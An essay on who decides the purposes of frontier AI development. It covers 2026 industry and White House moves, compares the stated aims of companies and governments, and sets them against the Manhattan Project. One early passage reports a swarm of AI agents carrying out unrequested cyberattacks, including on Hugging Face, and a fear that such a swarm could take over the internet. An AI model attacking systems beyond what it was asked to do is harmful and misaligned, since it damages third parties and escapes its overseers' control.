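# Public participation in decisions about the purposes of frontier AI development

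## Who sets the purposes of frontier AI now, and what public participation means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes the models as large-scale systems that can handle the most complex tasks. A few American companies build the best-known models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also have models. Nvidia designs many of the chips these models run on. Chinese companies compete with all of them.

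The US government gives frontier AI development little direction. Earlier in 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gives federal officials access to the most advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, and Trump shelved the order less than two weeks before he signed it, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

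Critics say this arrangement lacks a public purpose. A public purpose is an aim that someone answerable to a whole public states openly on its behalf, and that people can later use to judge the programme. One proposed remedy is public participation, meaning any arrangement through which people who are not officials, experts or company staff influence a decision.

### Four different decisions

Arguments about who should control AI often treat four separate decisions as one. The most basic is the decision about purposes, which is whether to build more capable systems at all, and for what ends. It includes whether anyone should try to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks) and, if so, whether the point is to cure diseases, make money, or stay ahead of a rival country.

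Another decision is how fast to develop AI. A speed limit presupposes that development continues, so people can agree on a limit while disagreeing completely about the purpose. A third decision is how a model should behave: what it refuses to do, and whose instructions come first when they conflict. Companies settle much of this in a model constitution, a written set of principles that they use to train and judge a model. The last decision is where people may use the finished system, such as in schools or weapons laboratories.

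The public can have a say in one of these decisions but not the others. For example, parents might vote on chatbots in their children's classrooms but have no say in whether the next, much stronger model should be built.

### Who decided in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that a surge of public and congressional outrage followed. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on his personal website, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he argued that companies must make their models more capable at a slower rate.

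Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building its successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for people to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the software platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

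The essay's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

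Musk endorsed the essay the same day ("Dario is right"), and so did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who promised to let evaluators in too. At that point the discussion was among the heads of three competing companies, in public posts. Berkowitz noted that one of them sells data-centre capacity to another. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained race was likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Karpf asked who should set the pace, and whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

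Amodei writes in the essay that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. In terms of the four decisions, this gives the public a say in use but leaves open who decides what the technology is for.

Trump responded on Monday 14 September that the country already had what it needed to regulate and prosecute AI companies (KSL, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*). He said all it required was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). He also threatened the companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development (Austin, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, 2026). This was one elected official's position, announced on social media without a vote in Congress.

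The threat mattered because antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, already made a joint slowdown legally difficult. The companies had been calling it the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. But the law did not stop any single company from slowing down alone. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Competition and the pursuit of profit discouraged companies from slowing down, and the White House did not want to lose the American lead over China.

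On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write common rules on how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents and which outsiders may audit them, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Nobody has yet set out how it would enforce the rules.

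The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to establish it did not win enough support inside the administration. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed a joint public-private regulator, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

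An industry working group handled this step. Its members discussed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, two former White House technology advisers and an investor, but had not yet approached all of them. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models (models that anyone can download) out of the first round of evaluations. All the reported candidates are former officials, investors or specialists.

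The companies modeled the new body on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and the new body would have no such oversight. The objection is strong because the companies had asked for a federal overseer and went ahead when they could not get one.

The White House then changed its tone. On 29 September Trump held a private lunch for technology executives and signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day. House Speaker Mike Johnson and members of the cabinet also attended the lunch, as did Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of Palantir, who did not sign, according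 to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Every guest in that account held high office or ran a large company.

The title needs explaining because, on the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In official American usage, the new term now covers ordinary chatbots as well as the hypothetical systems researchers mean by it.

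Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the Accord's four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that managers fix the problems.

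The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. None of these commitments sets a pace or an end for development, and none is legally binding. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

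The next morning Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who had attended the signing, revealed that his agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. The FTC enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. Austin interprets the sequence as leverage, with the administration able to approve the coordination it likes and keep open the option of an antitrust case against any coordination that slows things down. That interpretation rests partly on the timing and partly on an FTC official's comment about the investigation that "we need to win this SI race absolutely".

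On Sunday 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Ferguson and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, will head it, and that its other members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks. Trump's statement said it would coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). He did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Ruberry lists officials and one former official, and nobody from outside government and the technology business.

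### Where matters stood in early December

Amodei's own plan had progressed furthest. By November Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. The outline would leave American states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed both points.

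The other steps had produced less. The Accord was still voluntary. The Force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility. Counted from the announcement, that period ends at the start of February 2027. That deadline had not passed, and neither had the date by which the three companies hoped to launch their Standards Authority, the end of 2026 or early 2027.

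The November essay is also where the decision about purposes comes briefly into view. Amodei writes that the question was never just *whether* to build AI but also *how*, and goes on to reject stopping or pausing as both infeasible and undesirable. The argument has three parts. If careful developers stop, authoritarian states may get there first. The benefits are great. And it is possible to build AI safely, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. (If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, Amodei says, it would stop.)

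Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts the last part more than he argues for it, and that a company racing to set a good example also spurs its rivals to race towards superintelligence. If good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small, most of the important choices are about how to build; otherwise, whether to build is still an open question. Two private individuals were debating this online, and one of them runs a company whose business depends on the answer.

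### Being asked, being represented and deciding

People often say that the public was absent from these decisions. A few terms help in judging how far that is true.

Public participation, as defined above, includes many arrangements. At a New England town meeting, for instance, residents debate the town's budget and vote on it themselves.

Representation means acting or speaking for a public. The familiar route is election, as when voters in a Louisiana district chose Speaker Johnson to represent them. A representative can also be appointed, or a group can represent a population by being a fair sample of it, as the respondents to a good opinion poll are meant to be.

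In a consultation, the body in charge asks people for their views but makes the decision itself. When an American federal agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments, it has to consider them, but its officials still write the final rule.

Deliberation is discussion in which people hear evidence and each other's reasons before they judge. Members of a trial jury deliberate, unlike respondents to a telephone survey, even a well-sampled one.

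Sortition means choosing people by lottery. Ancient Athens filled its Council of Five Hundred this way. Modern organisers usually adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. A citizens' assembly combines sortition with deliberation. Its members learn about an issue, discuss it over several days and make recommendations.

These terms describe different features of a process, and one process can have several of them. Who makes the final decision is a separate question, and the simplest test is what happens when the people in power dislike the public's answer. If they only asked for views, they can still do as they planned. An elected representative can also go against the voters' wishes, but has to face them again at the next election. If the public decides, as in a binding referendum, the people in power have to accept the result.

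By that test the American public had some representation in the autumn of 2026. Voters had elected Trump, his vice president and the Speaker, and the congressional elections were only weeks away. Austin is plainly right that nobody elected Altman to choose how much harm the world should accept for the sake of AI's benefits, but overstates the case in writing that executives and officials were deciding "without any form of political accountability". Still, a vote for a president or a member of Congress also covers taxes, wars and everything else, so it doesn't show whether voters want anyone to build superintelligence. The executives answer to boards and investors. People outside the United States will live with the same systems but had even less representation, because they couldn't vote for anyone at that lunch. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union had called for international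 oversight of frontier AI, but no foreign government signed the Accord.

No one with power asked the public at any of these steps, even in a consultation, what frontier AI should be for. The closest thing to it is the Force's brief to coordinate engagement with industry and "public groups", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). If that engagement happens, it will be a form of consultation, and the Force will be free to ignore the answers.

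## Checking whether frontier AI has a stated public purpose

Critics say that nobody has told the public what frontier AI is for. If someone had, the lack of any consultation would matter less. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who works on citizens' assemblies, makes one of the clearest versions of this complaint in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay of August 2026. She starts with a short statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, had signed the month before. The signatories wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it "complements humans and benefits society". Landemore agrees with all of the statement, but points out that it gives society no role except to receive the benefits.

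Landemore finds the same gap in two recent forecasts. *AI 2027* describes a race to superintelligence in which the public is a population for elites to protect. In *Europe 2031*, the public is at best an audience to mobilise behind a plan made in Brussels and a few boardrooms. Neither forecast addresses what ordinary people want from the technology. That leaves open "the enormous question of what AI is for", which she thinks "cannot be answered in Washington or Beijing alone".

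A blunter version of the charge is that AI has no purpose at all. AI took decades of deliberate work and billions of dollars, but on this view, nobody has ever publicly said what they are building it for.

The argument that usually follows is that without a definite goal, competition in AI becomes a race with no finish line. Competitors need some way to tell who is ahead. If they had agreed that the point of AI was to cure tuberculosis, they could compare cures. Without a goal like that, they compare how capable their models are. Capability has no obvious maximum, so the race continues, and everyone in it is under pressure to give up other things they value to keep up. A definite goal would not prevent racing, but the race would end when someone reached the goal, as the race to the Moon between the Americans and the Soviets did.

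A single document stating a purpose would refute the blunt version of the charge, that frontier AI has no stated purpose. Landemore's complaint is about who gets to write such a document, so refuting it would take different evidence.

### Five questions about each text

Most of the relevant texts are public and short. The first step is to collect the founding and legal documents: company charters, share-offering documents, executive orders and laws. These are better evidence than publicity, which can differ from them. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes the mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, as "Inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program". The order Trump signed the same day compares it with the Manhattan Project. Older versions of documents are also useful, because aims get reworded.

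The next step is to answer five questions about each document, and to write "none" where it contains no answer:

1. What end state does it describe?
2. Who should benefit?
3. What would count as finished, or as a reason to stop?
4. Who may change the aim, and how?
5. Who can enforce it?

A statement expresses a purpose only if it includes an end state and identifies who should benefit. People can use that purpose to judge the work only if it also defines when the work is finished and when it should stop. "Put a man on the Moon and bring him back before 1970" has an obvious finish, unlike "benefit humanity". The rules for changing and enforcing the purpose show whether it belongs to the public or to the people who wrote it.

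### What the companies have written

OpenAI has written the most about its purpose. Its charter states a mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve this. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

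OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a rival is a real commitment on paper, but OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. The company has also repeatedly reworded its aims. A later page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention economic work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in April: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found them more political and more concerned with the present than the 2018 charter. They do not include the promise to stop and assist. The closest statement is that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Altman expects the principles to change again and promises to be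 open about when, how and why.

Two months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed three current goals in *Built for broad benefit*: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They give a date only for the automated researcher. They think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Over eight years, OpenAI has kept the same mission but has several times changed its account of what achieving it would look like.

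Anthropic's purpose has legal status. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked up the older versions and found that in 2021 the stated benefit was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current purpose is even harder to fail at, and it leaves out the condition under which Amodei says Anthropic would stop.

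Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people who are meant to benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors generally meet their duty if they were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved the decision. The company must report to its stockholders on its progress at least every two years, but the board chooses both the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The statute does not require the company to share the report with anyone else.

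Members of the public can buy shares in Anthropic, but that will not give them much say over its purpose. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on almost everything stockholders decide, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

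Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the shortest statement. Its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", according to its web page *Finding humour in AI*. Elsewhere on the site, Google DeepMind says AI will "ultimately" become AGI, and that it hopes to advance science, transform work and improve billions of lives. These statements set no end point and give no reason to stop. They also have no legal force, and Google could reword them at any time. The motto "Don't Be Evil", which featured prominently in Google's 2004 share prospectus, had no legal force either.

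### What governments have written

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 in January 2025. Its policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The US government therefore has a declared purpose for AI. But dominance is a position relative to other countries, and a country can always lose it, so the work of sustaining it never ends. On the website of the administration's *AI Action Plan*, the aim is likewise to win a race, on the theory that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

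The order also shows how fast such a purpose can change. It directed officials to review everything the government had done under President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, which Trump had already revoked, and to suspend or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. A later president can do the same to Trump's order. Under a standard closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government.

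The Genesis Mission is more specific. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to show the programme's computing platform working on at least one of them. The secretary revises the list every year and reports to the president. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) states the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

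Genesis is the closest the American government has come to setting a purpose that people could check, although the department would still have to say how it measures "impact". Critics mostly object to who set it. An essay on the legal commentary site CAFE objects that Trump created it by order, whereas Congress authorised or funded Apollo and the Human Genome Project, and that it serves a race "we've defined for ourselves". Zhang, in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, counts six uses of the phrase "subject to available appropriations", which means the money depends on Congress. Zhang also argues that Washington is acting as a customer for technology it does not own. Genesis is about using AI to do science, so its goal would not settle whether a private company should build superintelligence.

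In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The document sets targets of more than 90% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2030, and a fully "intelligent economy" and "smart society" by 2035, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A translation by Geopolitechs shows that it is addressed to provincial governments and ministries, so it works as an instruction to officials. Chinese citizens can't vote the State Council out if they dislike the aim.

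The targets are for spreading AI through the economy, and the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* identifies the same priority in the five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026. The plan is vaguer about building more capable systems. It calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", which *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes as deliberately cautious, with no timeline attached.

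The European Union's main text is the AI Act of 2024. Under its first article, the law exists to improve the EU's internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. The directly elected European Parliament passed it together with ministers from the member states. The European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models and require them to withdraw a model from the market. But these are purposes for regulating AI that companies sell in Europe, and the Act lets the companies decide why they are building it.

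| Text | End state | Who should benefit | Finished, or reason to stop | Who may change the aim | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter of OpenAI | AGI that benefits everyone | All of humanity | Success by OpenAI or others it helps; stops competing if a safe rival is close to AGI | OpenAI; no set procedure | Outsiders get no means in the charter |
| Legal purpose of Anthropic | None beyond "long-term benefit" | Humanity | None | Normally the board and stockholders, most of whose votes the founders control | Stockholders with 2% or $2 million of shares |
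| Mission of Google DeepMind | None | Humanity | None | Google | Outsiders get no means |
| US Executive Order 14179 | American dominance in AI | Americans | None | The president | The president |
| US Genesis Mission order | An AI platform that solves national scientific challenges | Americans | Doubled research productivity in a decade (Energy Department's goal) | The president; officials revise the challenges yearly | The president |
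| China's "AI+" policy | An intelligent economy and society by 2035 | China's economy and society | Over 90% adoption by 2030; no reason to stop | The State Council | The State Council, over ministries and provinces |
| EU AI Act | Trustworthy AI in a working single market | People and businesses in the EU | No finish; the Commission can have a model withdrawn | Parliament and member states | Regulators and courts |

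Every row of the table contains a purpose, so it is wrong to say that frontier AI has none. The problem is in the column on finishing and stopping. Any numbers there measure how widely people use AI or how much science they get out of it. None of the seven texts gives a level of capability that would be enough, or a level of danger at which development as a whole should end. The only condition for stopping competition is in OpenAI's promise to stand aside when someone else is about to build the same thing.

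The racing argument also holds up fairly well. American policy aims to stay ahead, a goal with no end point. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-offering document as a plan centred on recursive self-improvement, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. That is one commentator's summary of a very long filing, but it fits the pattern of a company whose stated goal is everyone's benefit and whose yearly decisions depend on what competitors do.

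### Does a general-purpose technology need a purpose?

Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that vague purposes are normal and let people who disagree about details work together. The US Constitution lists promoting "the general Welfare" among its aims, and few people think the country lacks a purpose because that phrase is hard to measure. I think this is right, but courts, elections and two centuries of argument have helped define "general Welfare". When Anthropic's board decides what "long-term benefit" requires, hardly anyone outside the company can overrule it.

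A better reply is that AI resembles electricity, which never had one purpose. Altman and Pachocki describe power lines reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. People got light and water pumps first, and later used electricity for things nobody had planned. If a committee had fixed the purpose of electricity in 1900, it would probably have missed refrigeration, radio and computers.

Still, governments did set public purposes for electricity programmes. In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had power from the grid. President Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to change that, and Congress made it permanent the next year. Anyone could check progress by counting the farms with power. The government had to decide who should get electricity, but not how they should use it. China's adoption target works in a similar way, so a general-purpose technology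 can still have a goal that people can check.

The comparison with electricity also leaves out the danger. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's share-offering document warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which no electric company had to disclose to its investors. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares today's AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, but thinks the most powerful systems may come to look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into weapons. If the nuclear comparison is right, it is reasonable to ask what these systems are for before anyone builds more of them.

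Some people would rather have no official aim. An official aim can be bad, and a government that decides what AI is for could use it against its critics. On this view, it is safer to give the technology to everyone and let them pursue their own ends. OpenAI's goal of a personal AGI that people use "in whatever way they choose" is the same idea. Altman contrasts it with a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence.

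I find this reply the most persuasive, at least about use. A novelist and a hospital don't need a common purpose to use the same model. But people can't each choose whether superintelligence exists. Someone who doesn't want it built will have to live with it if others build it, and a free subscription doesn't give them a say in that decision. Altman himself concedes much of what Landemore is asking for when he writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not only from AI labs. A public purpose could also be quite limited. Landemore would ask people what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do, and a short list of prohibitions would leave everyone free to pursue their own projects.

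### Is the working purpose to replace human labour?

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the discussion of vagueness misses the point, because the companies' conduct shows a definite purpose. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) says they are trying to "replace us with machines" and adds, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." He argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build the technology, whereas companies only ask people how they would adjust it.

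His best evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Amodei has called AI "a general labor substitute for humans". OpenAI lists an automated researcher first among its current goals, and this would take over the work of people including OpenAI's own staff.

Both chief executives reject the conclusion. Altman and Pachocki write, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and add that it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Amodei calls lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and says Anthropic tries to help customers do more with the workers they have. He also admits that large and lasting job losses may be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

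Expecting a result is different from aiming at it. A city that builds a motorway expects more noise, but noise isn't the motorway's purpose. Amodei similarly describes job loss as an effect he expects rather than a goal, and Lovely doesn't show that this account is insincere. Lovely's claim that no public would choose this future is also a prediction, which he supports with rhetorical questions rather than a vote or a survey.

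He does establish that the aim of helping everyone is compatible on paper with the ability to replace them, so we can't tell from the mission statements which one we will get. Amodei's remedies for job loss are mostly for governments to carry out, and include wage insurance, tax incentives to keep staff and, if necessary, long-term income support. None of them sets a level of job loss at which Anthropic would hold back a more capable model. Since the companies have stated no such limit, the public has to judge them by what they build.

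### The charge that survives

Critics can still fairly say that nobody answerable to a public has stated the purpose of making AI more capable clearly enough for people to tell whether the work has succeeded, failed or gone far enough. The European Parliament has legislated on AI, but its law covers how companies may sell it. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress stated purposes for federal AI research, including keeping America in the lead and preparing the workforce. But the Act instructs federal agencies, and Congress passed it before ChatGPT existed. Congress wrote purposes for atomic energy and NASA into law, but it has not done so for frontier AI development.

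Landemore's complaint about authorship remains almost entirely valid. Company leaders or executive officials wrote every text in the table except the EU Act, and stockholders are the only people outside government with a legal right to enforce any of the companies' purposes.

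## How the purpose of the atomic bomb was decided

Congress first wrote a purpose for atomic energy into law in August 1946, after the United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japanese cities. Both bombs came from the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that the US Army ran from 1942. A handful of officials chose the project's aim. Most of the members of Congress who voted to fund it, and most of the people who worked on it, did not know that they were helping to make a bomb.

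### The race against Germany

In 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms can split, the refugee physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it. They warned that a uranium bomb might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason American scientists pushed for such a large bomb project, according to *The Franck Report* (1945), a secret memorandum by Franck, Hughes and five other scientists on the project.

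From late 1941 a small Top Policy Group made the broad decisions about the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, its members were Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research; Vice President Henry Wallace; the secretary of war, Henry Stimson; and the army chief of staff, General George Marshall. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project in September 1942, wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the group had recommended a great expansion that June and that President Roosevelt had approved it. Of these men, only Roosevelt and Wallace had been elected, and voters had chosen them in 1940 without hearing anything about a bomb.

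America's aim was to have an atomic bomb before Germany did. This was more definite than anything in the mission statements of today's AI companies, and anyone who knew the aim could tell when it no longer applied. But nobody stated it openly, so it wasn't a public purpose.

### Getting the money from Congress

At the end of 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that building a bomb would cost about $400 million. He advised against asking Congress for the money in the usual way, because defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) explains that Congress had a reputation for leaking, and that Bush doubted any committee would see the bomb as more than science fiction. The final cost was about $2 billion.

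At first the War Department paid for the bomb with money that Congress had already given it. By 1944 it needed more, so Stimson, Marshall and Bush told the three leaders of the House of Representatives about the weapon, the building programme and the cost. The three approved "without reservation", according to Groves's later account, quoted in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010). Four senators also learned the secret. Of the 531 members of Congress, Groves listed only these seven, who came from both parties, as having been told.

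The officials hid the 1944 request, for $800 million, in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter, searched the records of the floor debates and found no real discussion of what was in the bill. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she describes how one senator was invited to the secret briefing by telephone an hour before it began and told not to tell even his staff. She also retells a story from Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, who saw a congressman revealing the secret to a reporter. Rayburn took the reporter aside and warned that no good American would publish the story, and the reporter kept quiet.

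By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion, and members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Stimson's deputy Robert Patterson (1945) reported growing impatience among members who could find out nothing officially. The War Department had already refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the plutonium plant in Washington State. Now Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, was threatening to demand an investigation. He told Patterson it was his duty to ask about "the purposes for which the War Department was spending public money".

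Patterson answered that the project was the department's most secret and most important, and that he himself did not know its nature. Engel wanted to know what the money was for, and Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he expected would satisfy Engel for the time being.

Pry argues that historians underrate Congress, since the project could not have gone ahead without its help. The argument holds for the seven congressional leaders, who knew the project's purpose and could have refused to help. The other members could not judge what they were voting to pay for, so their voters could not hold them to account for it.

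### After Germany's defeat

In late 1944, Allied investigators in Europe found papers showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb, resigned because of this, while the other scientists there kept working.

On 23 April 1945, two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves wrote to Stimson that there no longer seemed to be any possibility of Germany using an atomic bomb in the war. He began the memorandum by stating the bomb's purpose. It should help win the war sooner, "with a saving in American lives and treasure", and the country would be safer afterwards if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. He added that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

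He was partly right about "always". In May 1943 the project's military policy committee had discussed a Japanese naval base as the first target. But the scientists had joined a race against Germany. The new aim was serious too, because American soldiers were still dying in the Pacific and an invasion of Japan lay ahead. But no one outside the small group in charge made a fresh decision about whether the new aim justified the project. By then the plants were running and the bomber crews were training.

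Truman became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April. On 25 April, Stimson and Groves told him the full scope of the project in a meeting that lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves had a 23-page report, and he recalled Truman complaining, "I don't like to read papers." In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine anyone digesting the report during the meeting.

Historians disagree about whether Truman actually decided to use the bomb. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) sets out the main positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real decision, choosing among several forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans.

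Wellerstein goes furthest, saying in an interview with Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had found no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the final order to strike, which Stimson and Marshall approved. According to Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein's book argues that Truman's one real intervention was to agree with Stimson to spare Kyoto, and that Truman wrongly believed the first target was purely military. On 10 August, the day after the second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. He had always had the authority to do this, and until then other people's plans went ahead because he did not use it.

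### The attempts to reopen the question

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official Department of Energy history, its members included Bush and two other leaders of wartime science, officials from the Navy and State departments, and James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state. None of them was there to speak for the public. The committee also met executives from DuPont, Westinghouse and two other companies.

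The committee spent little time on whether to use the bomb. On 31 May it agreed that the best target would be an important war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and it advised attacking without warning. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, changed his mind and wrote on 27 June that Japan should get a warning first, so that the United States would keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation".

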